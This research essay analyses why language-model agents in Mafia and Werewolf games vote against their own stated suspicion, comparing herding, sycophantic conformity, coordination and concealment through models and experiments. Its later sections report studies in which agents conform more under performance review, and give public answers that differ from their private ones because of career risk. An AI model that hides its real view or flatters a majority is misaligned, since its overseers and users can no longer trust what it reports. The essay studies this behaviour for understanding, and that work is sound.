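# Herding or concealment: why language-model agents vote against their own stated suspicion

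## Why an agent might vote against its own suspicion

Hidden-role games set a small secret group of players against a larger group that must find them by talking and voting. The best known is Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986. Werewolf is the same game with wolves instead of gangsters, and Avalon is a related game. Researchers now run these games with language models as players. The games suit this research because the computer running them stores the secret roles, so researchers can check players' claims against the truth.

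An agent in these games sometimes names one player as its main suspect and then votes to remove another. This could be herding, where the agent goes along with the majority, or concealment, where it hides what it thinks. The two explanations lead to quite different judgements of the agent's honesty, and we can't tell from the vote alone which is correct.

### How the game works

Rules vary, but the version Brand analysed in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026) is typical. Each player draws a secret role at random. A few are Mafia members, one is usually the detective, and the rest are villagers. The Mafia members know one another, while everybody else knows only their own role.

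During the day, all the players talk openly until more than half of them agree on one person to eliminate. That person leaves, and the rest learn whether that person was Mafia. At night, the Mafia members confer privately and choose a player to remove, while the detective secretly inspects one player and learns whether that player is Mafia. The villagers and the detective win if no Mafia member remains. The Mafia wins as soon as the others no longer form a majority. The instructions to human participants in *Putting the Con in Context* (2022) describe this more simply as the point when the two sides are equal in number.

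Each side wins or loses as a whole, so a villager can be eliminated early and still win. Staying alive is useful mainly because living players can talk and vote. A public vote also gives the other players evidence about the voter. A villager votes mainly to eliminate someone, but a Mafia member needs to pass for a villager until the end, so it has to think harder about how its vote looks.

### How a language model plays

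An agent here is a language model plus the software that supplies it with text and carries out its decisions. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, ran a nine-player Werewolf game with three werewolves, three villagers, a seer (the detective under another name), a witch and a hunter. Before each decision, the software gives the model a packet of text containing the public history of speeches, votes and deaths, any private events its role allows it to see, the living players, and the legal actions. A werewolf's packet, unlike a villager's, also names its teammates. The model answers in text, a parser picks out the intended action, and a checker tests whether the rules allow it. If either step fails, the software records the failure and substitutes a safe legal action where it can.

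An agent may reveal its suspicion in open discussion, or in private notes if the set-up provides for them. Researchers can also ask the agent directly. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) presents a tool for doing this in seven-player Mafia. After every public remark, the tool copies each living agent's conversation, adds a question, such as a request to rank the living players by suspicion, and stores the answer where the agent that goes on playing never sees it. Such a question is a private probe. "Belief" below means the estimate that an agent gives in its notes or in answer to a probe. The term does not imply that the agent has inner experience or that the estimate governs what it does.

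### Seven players and one vote

Suppose seven players remain, and everyone knows that exactly one is Mafia. One of the villagers is a language-model agent. In its private notes, it gives Casey a 60% chance of being Mafia, Alex 30%, and the other four players 10% between them. Those four have all accused Alex in the discussion, and the agent votes for Alex.

This vote is a mismatch because it went to someone other than the villager's top suspect, and a bandwagon vote because it went where the crowd was heading. Neither term explains why the villager voted that way. At least five causes would fit, and for each, the villager could truthfully give a one-sentence explanation if asked.

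| Explanation | What the villager might truthfully answer | Top suspect at the moment of voting |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief (informational conformity) | "Four people have noticed something about Alex that I missed. I now think it is Alex." | Alex |
| Normative conformity or sycophancy | "I still think it is Casey, but I did not want to stand alone against everyone." | Casey |
| Tactical coordination | "I would rather remove Casey, but only Alex can get enough votes." | Casey |
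| Concealment | "I think it is Casey, and I do not want Casey to find that out." | Casey |
| Failure to act on the belief | "I had Casey as the likeliest. I have no reason to give you for voting Alex." | Casey |

A private probe at the moment of the vote would help to identify a changed belief, because an agent that had changed its mind would answer "Alex". If it answered "Casey", the other four explanations would all remain possible. The timing of the probe matters because notes from before the accusations can make a villager that has changed its mind look like one that is voting against its own view.

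### Persuaded, or only going along

Psychologists studied the difference between persuasion and compliance long before language models existed. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine students matched a line with one of three others, a task that people working alone get wrong less than 1% of the time. All but one of the students were confederates of the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates announced the same wrong answer, nearly all of them before the real subject's turn. Across 123 subjects, 36.8% of the answers on those rounds followed the majority, although about a quarter of the subjects never gave in.

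A single opponent hardly affected Asch's subjects. Their error rate rose to 31.8% with three opponents and 35.1% with four, and larger majorities added little. One truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of the level under a unanimous majority. In the example, four accusers oppose the villager's view and nobody shares it, and four is about the number of opponents at which the pressure on Asch's subjects levelled off.

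Asch then asked the subjects why they had yielded, and reported their answers in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Some still saw the lines correctly but concluded that the group must be right. Others knew the group was wrong but went along so as not to appear peculiar. A few seemed not to realise that they had yielded. Many gave mixed accounts. One said that he had probably been wrong, but also that he did not want to make a fool of himself and that "we all want to be with the bandwagon". Asch reported that all the yielding subjects underestimated how often they had conformed. So a sincere answer to "why did you vote for Alex?" can be incomplete or mistaken, at least in people, and more than one row of the table can apply to the same vote.

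The names for these two kinds of influence also date from 1955. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard defined informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality" and normative influence as an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". They added that the two commonly occur together.

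To separate the wish to avoid disapproval from the use of others' answers as evidence, Deutsch and Gerard had some students do Asch's task face to face with three confederates, while others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. If people conformed only to avoid disapproval, anonymity should have removed most of the effect. Students averaged 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind partitions, which is still far more than people make alone, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were also treating the others' answers as evidence. Some students did not realize they were anonymous, so full anonymity might have lowered the second figure further.

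Shared stakes had the opposite effect. When Deutsch and Gerard told anonymous students that they formed a team competing for theatre tickets, errors rose to 12.47, even though every error counted against the team. Villagers in Mafia also share a prize, so their common interest in being right does not guarantee that they will vote independently.

Another of their variations is relevant to how researchers record an agent's suspicion. Anonymous students who wrote their own answer on paper before hearing the others made 1.37 errors on average, compared with 3.90 for those who wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each round. An agent's private notes stay in the text it reads before voting, whereas a MafiaScope probe leaves nothing in that text. Notes and probes may therefore not be interchangeable, though it remains to be tested whether notes commit a model to its answer as paper seems to have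 committed those students.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, applied the distinction to language models. They measure normative conformity as the difference between how often a model follows the others when its prompt says that the ballot carries its name and how often it does so when the prompt says that the ballot is anonymous. This measure does not require assuming that a model feels embarrassment. The table lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is addressing rather than follow its own judgement, in the same row as normative conformity because in both cases the agent gives way without being convinced.

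### Reasons that come from the game

A vote in Mafia counts toward a total, which gives a villager a motive to coordinate that Asch's subjects lacked, since their answers decided nothing. If nobody else will vote for Casey, a vote for Casey achieves nothing, and a villager who sees a 30% chance that Alex is guilty may well prefer removing Alex to removing someone it thinks is almost certainly innocent. This motive looks rather weak in the example, though, because four votes are a majority of seven. If the four accusers vote as they have spoken, Alex leaves the game whatever the villager does, so coordination explains the villager's vote only if it thinks one of them might not.

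An agent may conceal its suspicion because of what the other players would infer from its vote. If Casey is the Mafia member, Casey chooses tonight's victim, and a player who has just voted for Casey is an obvious choice. The villager may also want to avoid being asked why it is protecting Alex. This second worry comes close to normative conformity, because Mafia players tend to express disapproval by voting. In principle, one way to tell concealment from conformity is to ask how the agent would vote if standing out had no bad consequences in the game. An agent that was concealing its view would then vote for Casey, while one that was conforming to fit in would still vote for Alex.

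The last possibility is that the agent had no motive. Karpov and colleagues point out that an agent may lose because it misjudged someone, or because it judged correctly and then chose badly, and that these two problems need different fixes. A model might fail to use its own notes in a long transcript, or it might repeat Alex's name in its vote because the name keeps coming up in the discussion. The software can also cause the mismatch. In a system like that of Gao and colleagues, a garbled reply can lead to a substitute action, so the log contains a vote the model never chose. Anyone looking for a motive should check for this first.

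### What counts as a deviation depends on the role

So far the voter has been a villager, who wants the Mafia out and so should want its top suspect out. Suppose instead that there are two Mafia members, the voter and Casey. The voter knows that Casey is Mafia, but its vote for Alex is unsurprising because it helps the voter's side. A vote for Casey would need explaining, since it would match what the voter knows but harm its own side. The likely reason would be concealment, because if Casey is about to be voted out anyway, a teammate who joins in looks innocent.

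Gao and colleagues run into this difficulty. They record a deviation whenever an agent's action differs from the one its beliefs about roles suggest, such as voting for player 5 when player 3 ranks as the most likely werewolf. These beliefs come from a separate rule-based tracker and may differ from what the model itself would say. The paper sorts deviations into harmful ones, justified overrides in which the agent makes better use of the context, and strategic ones. Its example of a strategic deviation is a werewolf voting against a teammate to reduce suspicion. But a werewolf knows who its teammates are, and the system can lock that belief in place. If the suggested vote were always for the most likely werewolf, voting against a teammate would match the belief, and every werewolf vote against a non-teammate would count as a deviation. The example makes sense only if the suggested vote already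 takes the agent's role into account.

A workable baseline is the player the agent would eliminate if it alone decided, given its side and its beliefs about the roles. A villager who assigns each player *j* a probability *p<sub>j</sub>* of being Mafia would choose the player with the highest *p<sub>j</sub>*. A Mafia member, for whom every *p<sub>j</sub>* is 0 or 1, would choose a player with *p<sub>j</sub>* = 0, preferably a dangerous one. A deviation is a vote for anyone else. The baseline leaves out how others will vote and what they will think, so when tactical coordination or concealment changes an agent's vote, that vote counts as a deviation with a reason.

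Mismatch and deviation therefore do not always occur together. Suppose the voter is Mafia and Alex and Casey are both villagers. The voter says it suspects Casey, then votes for Alex. That is a mismatch, but either elimination suits the Mafia. The voter deceives the others by announcing a suspicion it never held, and the vote adds little to that deception.

Innocent players also conceal things, so concealment is not a reliable sign of guilt. *Mafia* (2008), a mathematical study of the game, reports that even one detective changes the game dramatically, which gives the Mafia good reason to find and kill the detective early. Brand proved a strategy optimal for games with one Mafia member and one detective. In it, the detective's first message reaches the group through a cryptographic procedure that hides who sent it, and the detective steps forward only after identifying the Mafia member, when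 the next vote ends the game. The Mafia member can do no better by day than to behave exactly as a villager would.

Agents that play through ordinary conversation have no such procedure, so a detective among them has to hide by talking and voting like everyone else. In a game with two Mafia members, a detective who has already found Casey guilty might still join the vote against Alex, hoping to survive the night and inspect one more player.

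## What theory predicts for herding and for concealment

A detective who joins the vote against Alex to stay hidden casts the same ballot as a villager whom the accusers have convinced. Economists have a well-developed model of how the villager votes, and a short inequality describes when the detective joins in. Applying both to the same example shows how strong each motive must be to sway a vote, and which changes to the game would make the two players vote differently.

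### How an informational cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, set out to explain why people who care only about choosing correctly can still copy one another. In their model, people choose between two options, one after another. Each has a private clue that is right more often than not and sees the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them.

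In a game of Mafia, suppose that either Alex or Casey is guilty, with equal probability, and that each villager has a private clue that points to the guilty player 70% of the time. Two villagers, Dana and Robin, have already voted for Alex, each following their own clue. The agent's clue points to Casey.

If Alex is guilty, the probability of these three clues is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If Casey is guilty, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The chance that Alex is guilty is therefore 70%. The agent's own clue cancels one of the two votes, leaving one vote against Alex. An agent that wants only to be right votes for Alex, and the vote is sincere because the agent now believes Alex is probably guilty.

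The agent would have voted for Alex whichever way its clue pointed, so the next player learns nothing from its vote. That player sees three votes for Alex but only two clues' worth of evidence. If its own clue is against Casey, it faces the same 7 to 3 odds, as does every later player with such a clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, which they define as a situation where a person's action "does not depend on his private information signal".

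The 7 to 3 figure assumes that Robin's vote revealed Robin's clue, but it might not have. If Robin's clue had pointed to Casey, Dana's vote would have cancelled it and left Robin with even odds. In the 1992 model, a player with even odds tosses a coin, so Robin votes for Alex 85% of the time if Alex is guilty and 65% of the time if Casey is. The agent's odds then shrink to 17 to 13, or about 57%, which is still enough to justify following Dana and Robin. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that the first two choices reveal both clues if the second player always follows their own clue when the evidence is tied.

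Cascades often settle on the wrong answer. With clues that are right 70% of the time and the coin-toss rule, the survey's formula gives a 75% chance that the cascade is correct, only five percentage points better than a player relying on their own clue. If all players could see each other's clues, a large group would almost certainly get the right answer.

Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year. According to the survey, the right answer in his model is a single point on a line, and a near miss earns nothing. Some people have no clue, and the others have one that is either exactly right or worthless. It is therefore better to copy someone who may have found the exact point than to choose a point nearby. In this respect his model is closer to Mafia, because a villager with many suspects also gets no partial credit for accusing the wrong person.

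### What four accusers are worth

In the seven-player example, the villager puts Casey at 60% and Alex at 30% in its notes, which is odds of 2 to 1 for Casey. If the villager wrote the notes before the discussion, a single independent accusation against Alex from someone who is right 70% of the time would shift the odds to 7 to 6 for Alex, enough to change the villager's mind legitimately.

How much weight the four accusations should get depends on whether the accusers reached their views independently. If three of them repeated the fourth, the four accusations count as one clue, and the odds are 7 to 6. If all four judged independently, the odds are about 15 to 1, even though the vote count is the same. Players that run on the same language model may also misread a remark in the same way, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate opinions, even if none of them copied.

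If the villager had already considered the accusations when it wrote its notes, this reasoning does not apply. The villager suspected Casey despite them, so its vote for Alex needs another explanation.

The cascade model also leaves out two features of the game. First, players talk, so they can share their reasons as well as their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that credible, costless communication would lead people to the right answer, but talk in Mafia is not credible, because someone is lying. Second, a Mafia player's reward depends heavily on what later players do, so a player can gain from concealment. In the 1992 model, rewards do not depend on later choices, so nobody gains by misleading the people who choose next.

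Under the model, one possible way to tell a cascade from social pressure is by how easily it breaks. A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little new evidence can break it. In the example with Dana and Robin, one new public clue pointing to Casey, no better than the private clues, would bring the agent's odds back to even, while a clue against Casey's main accuser would have no effect. Conformity that rests on punishment is harder to break, and Bikhchandani and colleagues write that such bandwagons become more robust the longer they last.

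Language models may not fit this pattern. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend unfamiliar songs one after another from their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. They had no role to hide and earned nothing by agreeing. In the benchmark experiment with humans, the popularity ranking moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. In groups drawn from 13 language models, the ranking moved closer in some and further away in others, and the average change was close to zero when the list put popular songs at the top. The comparison is loose because the human participants listened to and downloaded a different set of songs. Still, these agents kept following early choices without any threat, so persistent herding by a language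 model is poor evidence that the threat of disapproval caused it.

### When hiding a suspicion pays

Now suppose that the villager still believes Casey is the likelier culprit. Voting for Casey has a possible benefit, since the vote might decide the outcome, and a possible cost, since it might draw attention. The villager does better by voting with the majority when

*r* × *V* > *a* × (*p<sub>s</sub>* − *p<sub>m</sub>*) × *L*

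where

- *r* is the added risk of elimination from dissenting, whether by day or by night;
- *V* is the value of surviving;
- *a* is the chance that the villager's vote decides which of the two suspects leaves;
- *p<sub>s</sub>* and *p<sub>m</sub>* are the probabilities that the top suspect and the majority's target are guilty;
- *L* is the gain from removing a guilty player.

The left side is the expected cost of standing out. The right side is what an honest vote can be expected to achieve.

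In the example, *p<sub>s</sub>* is 0.6 for Casey and *p<sub>m</sub>* is 0.3 for Alex. Let removing a guilty player be worth 1 and surviving be worth 0.5. Suppose the vote has a 10% chance of deciding the outcome, perhaps because an accuser might waver, and dissent raises the villager's risk of elimination by 10 percentage points. The expected loss from dissent is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03, so the villager votes for Alex.

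With a secret ballot, nobody can trace the vote, so *r* falls to 0. The villager's beliefs are the same in both cases, but dissent now carries no penalty and its benefit is still 0.03, so the villager votes for Casey.

The result depends on the numbers. If the vote had more than a one-in-six chance of deciding the outcome, the villager would vote for Casey even in public. If all four accusers were certain to vote for Alex, *a* would be 0 and any risk would justify joining them. A secret ballot would not help an experimenter then, because both sides of the inequality would be 0 and the villager would have no reason to prefer either vote. The test therefore needs a position in which the vote might change the outcome.

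A value of 0.5 for survival is probably too high for an ordinary villager. The Mafia removes someone every night, so if this villager dies, another player usually lives who would otherwise have died. The villagers' side loses only the difference in usefulness between the two, which is small for a villager with no special knowledge but can be large for a detective with an inspection still to come. With *r* at 0.1, concealment is no longer worthwhile once *V* drops below 0.3. An ordinary villager that hides its suspicion therefore either expects a high risk or values its own survival more than its side's interest justifies. A language model might do the latter because its prompt includes an instruction to stay alive.

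### Concealment in optimal play

Game theorists have studied versions of Werewolf in which dissent is far more dangerous than this. Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, analysed one without a detective. The villagers have no evidence about who the werewolves are, so their best strategy is to choose a victim at random, by a procedure the werewolves cannot rig. All the players name a number at the same time. They add the numbers and divide by the number of players, and the remainder determines who is chosen. Everyone must then vote for that person, and the group treats anyone who refuses as a werewolf.

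Refusing would mean near-certain elimination, so the werewolves comply even when the lot picks one of their own. They stop complying once a vote begins with as many werewolves as villagers. If the lot then picks a werewolf, they all vote for a villager and force a tie, which the rules break at random. This reveals all the werewolves, but the villagers no longer have the numbers to outvote them. When five players remain at nightfall and two are werewolves, the late switch raises the werewolves' chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8. Wang's werewolves follow the majority as long as defying it would endanger them in later rounds. A villager with a private hunch would also have to vote against that hunch whenever the lot picked someone else, without herding or deceiving anyone.

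Optimal play is harder to work out once special roles enter the game. Bi and Tanaka (2015), in *対話のない人狼ゲームの戦略* ("Strategies for the Werewolf game without dialogue"), added a seer and a guard, who protects players at night, and limited what each side could do to make the calculation feasible. They used CFR+, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts both sides' strategies until neither side could gain more than a tiny amount by switching. The best strategies were mixed: they assigned probabilities to several actions instead of prescribing one, and some of the actions were counterintuitive.

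Bi and Tanaka then applied the method to the "stealth werewolf" strategy, in which every werewolf behaves like an ordinary villager and none claims a special role. In this version the seer had to come forward on the first day, and the guard never did. With the usual number of werewolves, the villagers' side had a better than even chance of winning. Wang cites the analysis for its conclusion that stealth is not a good strategy. The evidence for that is indirect, because the analysis compares the werewolves' chances with the even odds of a fair game, not with their chances using a bolder strategy under the same rules.

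Instead of hiding, a werewolf can pose as the seer. *Strategies for an Autonomous Agent Playing the "Werewolf game"* (Nagayama, Abe and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "swindle werewolf". The swindler can mislead the villagers but becomes an easy target for inspection or elimination, while the stealth werewolf attracts less suspicion and has less influence. The cascade model helps explain the swindler's influence, because a player whom others believe to be even slightly better informed can start a cascade alone (survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, 2021). In 431 games between people on an online bulletin board, Nagayama and colleagues found that werewolves won more often when their most talkative member wrote more messages. This fits the idea that hiding reduces influence, but it may also be because werewolves who survive longer have more time to write.

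These analyses have limited relevance to votes. A stealth werewolf is weak because it claims no special role, which does not show that joining a majority vote is a mistake. The mixed strategies are more relevant to inferring motives from votes. If good play involves randomising, a skilled player may have chosen Alex only because their policy is to do so sometimes.

### Disapproval as a cost

Dissent can have consequences other than elimination. The economist Timur Kuran studied people who hide their views because of how others would react, and called this preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", where a private preference is what the person would express without social pressure.

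Kuran's term, preference falsification, covers both normative conformity and concealment. A villager who wants Casey out but publicly votes for Alex falsifies a preference whether it fears embarrassment or murder. The term does not cover a changed belief, because the villager's private preference has then changed too. It also excludes tactical coordination, where a villager votes for Alex because Casey cannot get enough votes to be eliminated. That villager would vote the same way in secret, so it is not yielding to pressure.

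Normative conformity adds a penalty, *d*, to the left side of the inequality, representing disapproval that has no effect on the game. If *r* is 0 and *d* is 0.05, the villager votes for Alex, just as it did when it feared elimination. For a language model, *d* can represent a tendency to agree that it learned in training.

In a passage of the original paper quoted in *Quick Take*, an essay on his work, Kuran also argues that people value expressing their preferences and so lose something by hiding them. Some therefore speak out even when they know that they are powerless and that it will damage their reputation. A model trained to be honest might have a comparable tendency. It could vote for Casey even when its vote cannot change anything, whereas the basic inequality predicts that it would join the majority to avoid even a tiny risk.

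### Different motives, same vote

With plausible numbers, each of the five explanations leads the villager to vote for Alex:

- It has changed its belief. One independent accusation moved the odds from 2 to 1 for Casey to 7 to 6 for Alex.
- It is conforming. Disapproval costs 0.05, and an honest vote is worth 0.03.
- It is concealing its suspicion. The risk of elimination costs 0.05, and an honest vote is worth 0.03.
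- It is coordinating. It thinks a vote for Alex has a 10% chance of removing Alex when nobody would otherwise leave, while a vote for Casey has only a 2% chance of removing Casey. The vote for Alex is worth 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the vote for Casey 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012.
- It has failed to act on its belief. No calculation lay behind the vote.

Tamai (2019), in *Analyis of Strategies in Werewolf Game by 3 Players*, found that coordination can matter even in a three-player game, where the reasonable way to vote changed considerably once a player anticipated the others' votes.

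An experimenter, however, can replay the same position many times with one feature changed, and the explanations then lead to different predictions. The table shows how the share of votes for Alex should change under each explanation if it alone were true.

| Change to the game | Changed belief | Normative conformity or sycophancy | Tactical coordination | Concealment | Failure to act on the belief |
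|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ballot becomes secret | Same | Falls | Same | Falls | Same |
| The game ends after this vote, which stays public | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Same |
| The agent becomes a detective, with the same suspicions | Same | Same | Same | Rises | Same |
| The agent learns that the accusers have no evidence | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Casey can win, because one ballot picked at random decides | Same | Same, or falls a little | Falls | Same, or falls a little | Same |
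| Fresh copies of the agent face the same decision | Mostly Alex | Mostly Alex | Mostly Alex | Mostly Alex, or a deliberate mix | Scattered, unless the same error recurs |

The random ballot removes the reason to coordinate, because a vote for Casey now has as good a chance of counting as a vote for Alex. With seven voters that chance is one in seven, so an honest vote is worth about 0.043. This is still less than the 0.05 that the concealing or conforming villager loses by voting honestly, but a villager with a slightly weaker motive to conceal or conform would switch to an honest vote.

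Repeating the decision is the least reliable of these tests. A model that always copies the most frequent name will look purposeful because it makes the same mistake every time, while a concealing player that follows a mixed strategy will look confused because its vote varies.

### Why a secret ballot is not enough

A secret ballot makes the villager less likely to vote for Alex under both normative conformity and concealment. Secrecy removes *d*, because nobody knows whom to disapprove of, and *r*, because nobody knows whom to punish. If the villager switches to Casey, the experimenter learns that being seen affected its vote, but not whether *d* or *r* was responsible.

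This limits what we can borrow from experiments outside the game. Bito and colleagues use the gap between named and anonymous ballots, which is a reasonable measure of normative conformity when an agent has nothing to fear from later rounds. In Mafia, the same gap would reflect both conformity and concealment.

To separate them, the experimenter must vary both whether the ballot is secret and whether later rounds follow, which gives four versions of the position. A concealing villager responds to secrecy only when there are later rounds to survive, whereas a conforming villager responds in both cases, because the others can disapprove of its final vote too. With the numbers used above, the concealing villager votes for Casey in a public final vote, because dissent then carries no penalty and a benefit of 0.03. The conforming villager still votes for Alex, because the 0.05 penalty from disapproval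 is larger than that benefit.

This works only if the experimenter keeps the stakes constant. Ending the game takes away the villagers' chance to correct a mistake, which could make removing the guilty player now more valuable. If *L* doubled to 2, an honest vote would be worth 0.06, and the conforming villager would also switch to Casey, which would look like concealment.

If a model has a trained habit of agreeing with the majority whether or not anyone is watching, secrecy will not change its vote, and that test alone will make it look as though the majority persuaded it. Telling the model that the accusers have no evidence would help distinguish habit from persuasion, because a persuaded villager should then go back to voting for Casey, while one acting from habit should not.

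### Experiments that separated motives in people

Laboratory experiments have separated some of these motives by changing what participants earn or can see, although none of the participants had a secret role to protect. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) gave each person a private clue about which of two states a random draw had selected. People then announced their decisions one at a time in random order, each knowing all the earlier decisions. The experimenters varied only the basis for payment.

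When people earned money for being right individually, cascades formed, as in an earlier experiment by Anderson and Holt. When pay depended on whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. When people earned more for matching the majority than for being right, substantial cascades appeared again. Herds therefore formed both when people wanted to be correct and when they had a reason to agree, and it would have been hard to tell the two cases apart from the decisions alone.

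The majority-pay version is closest to the villagers' position in Mafia, since villagers win or lose together. In that version, players who follow their own clues give later voters more information, and one wrong vote does no harm if the majority is right. This evidence suggests that villagers should herd less than players who care only about their own accuracy.

Deutsch and Gerard's student teams, by contrast, conformed more when they shared a prize. Two differences in their task may explain this. Each error counted against the team, so an independent answer was not a risk-free contribution to a group decision. The majority was also plainly wrong, whereas Hung and Plott's participants were combining real clues. Shared stakes can therefore increase or reduce conformity, depending on whether a player thinks the team needs its information or its agreement.

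Goeree and Yariv (2015), in *Conformity in the lab*, removed the informational reason for following others. Before deciding, each participant chose to see either an informative private clue or the choices of earlier participants who had not seen a private clue. Those choices contained no information about the right answer, so someone interested only in accuracy should always have taken the private clue.

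Participants chose the useless history 34% of the time, and 88% of those who chose it followed it. When the majority's decision determined everyone's pay, the share choosing the history rose to 51%, but only 59% of them followed the majority. Multiplying these figures suggests that people chose the history and followed it in about 30% of decisions in each version. The effect remained when the stakes were five times higher, and participants then chose the history nearly half the time in both versions.

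Goeree and Yariv interpret this as a taste for conformity, and argue that the majority-pay results rule out strategic voting and a dislike of unequal earnings as explanations. But some participants may not have realised that the earlier choices were uninformative, which could produce the same behaviour. A Mafia experiment that gives the villager four accusers with no evidence would have the same problem, so the experimenter would need to ask the villager privately how much it thinks the accusers know.

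## Controlled experiments in which agents have no role to hide

Language models also follow others when nobody has a secret role, nobody can be eliminated and the prompt gives no reason to deceive. How often they do so matters for Mafia because a model's vote for Alex is weak evidence of concealment if the model would have joined the four accusers even with no role to hide.

### A vote about fruit

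Bito and colleagues chose a question with no right answer. Each model reads that it is in a meeting with 19 other people, who will decide by majority vote whether to display an apple or a banana in the room. The prompt assigns it a private preference, say for the apple. The model then reads that it has informally asked a few of the others, who all prefer the banana. It replies with a single vote.

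The two main versions of the prompt differ only in the sentence that makes the ballot named or secret. Bito and colleagues ran each version 120 times for each number of peers. They swapped the two fruits and averaged the results, in case a model preferred one fruit. The conformity rate is the share of votes that went to the peers' choice.

They then added other details to the prompt, one at a time:

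| What the model reads | What it reads in the comparison version | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|---|
| The ballot is named | The ballot is secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in its performance review | The vote will not count | 5 of 6 |
| The peers are regular teammates it will go on working with | The peers are strangers it will not work with again | 4 of 6 |
| The peers have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting | The peers have not seen the room | 5 of 6 |

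The first row comes from the version with four peers, the same as the number of accusers in the Mafia example. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B all followed the peers more often when the ballot was named. Llama 3.1 70B followed them every time, so the prospect of working together again could not raise its rate. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to anything in the table.

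The last row concerns informational conformity, because people who have seen the room might know which fruit suits it. Five models responded to that too, so the same model can follow others for both reasons.

These results are good evidence that being identifiable can change a model's vote, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Three of the models ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so 120 runs of one prompt are closer to one decision repeated than to 120 separate decisions. The preference is also only a line in the prompt, given without reasons, and a model loses nothing by dropping it. And the teammate condition changes two things at once, since a model may give more weight to the opinion of people it has worked with before.

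Bito and colleagues also tested whether models follow some speakers more than others. Four of the six models were more likely to follow a speaker whose proposals had won support in earlier meetings. In three models, some of that influence passed to a stranger wearing the same colour of shirt, but one model showed the reverse and two never followed the stranger. In Mafia, a player whose earlier accusations attracted votes might gain similar influence, even if those accusations were wrong.

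### Do the two kinds of conformity look different inside the model?

Bito and colleagues looked for a difference in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output. They recorded the activations at each of the successive layers that process the text, just before the model began its answer. They subtracted the secret-ballot activations from the named-ballot ones to get a direction for normative conformity. To get a direction for informational conformity, they subtracted the activations recorded when peers had not seen the room from those recorded when peers had seen it.

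They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose quickly in the last five layers. Bito and colleagues attribute this rise to the processing of the final output, which both cases share. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal mechanisms, and describe the analysis as ongoing.

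This seems to me the weakest part of the evidence.

One pair of prompts is about ballots and the other is about rooms, so a model would probably represent them differently even if it never followed anyone. A better comparison would hold the prompt fixed and contrast runs in which the model followed its peers with runs in which it did not. Other researchers ask more directly whether an agent that gave in still represents the view it abandoned, and *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that it often does.

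### Is it strategy to conform before a performance review?

A strategic deviation is a vote that an agent casts against its own view because it expects an advantage. A model seems to do this when it keeps voting for the apple until it learns that the vote will count in its performance review, then switches to the banana. In the earlier inequality, a named ballot mainly adds *d*, disapproval with no further effect, while a review adds something closer to *r* × *V*, the risk of a later loss multiplied by its size. GPT-5.1 behaved like an agent that has a small *d* but still responds to later consequences.

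However, the sentence about the review leaves out what the reviewers want, and they might value independent judgement. A model that switches may either have inferred that reviewers tend to like agreement, which would be strategic, or have learned from text about workplaces that people go along when their jobs are at stake, and be reproducing that pattern without expecting any particular result.

One way to tell these explanations apart would be to add to the prompt that the review rewards people who vote for what they personally prefer. A strategic model should then return to the apple, while a model that associates reviews with agreement might not. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test. Some agents read that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement. Others read that contradicting the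 group had negative consequences and that their evaluation depended partly on cohesion. The second set of agents sided with the majority more often. But the first prompt also included an instruction to answer honestly, and the second an instruction to defer to the group, so following instructions alone would produce the same result.

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), two agents with no such instructions spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript early. At each turn, an agent gave a public response and an off-the-record one that the other agent would never see. When the prompt gave only basic roles, the targeted agents took different positions in the two responses about 3% of the time. This rose to roughly 40% when the prompt described a relationship in which an agent had something to lose by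 disagreeing openly. Extra background that strengthened each agent's own position had almost no effect, so more social detail alone does not explain the rise.

With a costly shared history, the gap was 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In some off-the-record responses, agents said they had agreed in public because of career risk or a debt to a sponsor. If those explanations are accurate, the agents were acting strategically without any stated goal. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They treat the off-the-record responses as outputs for a different audience, not as evidence of what the model really believes.

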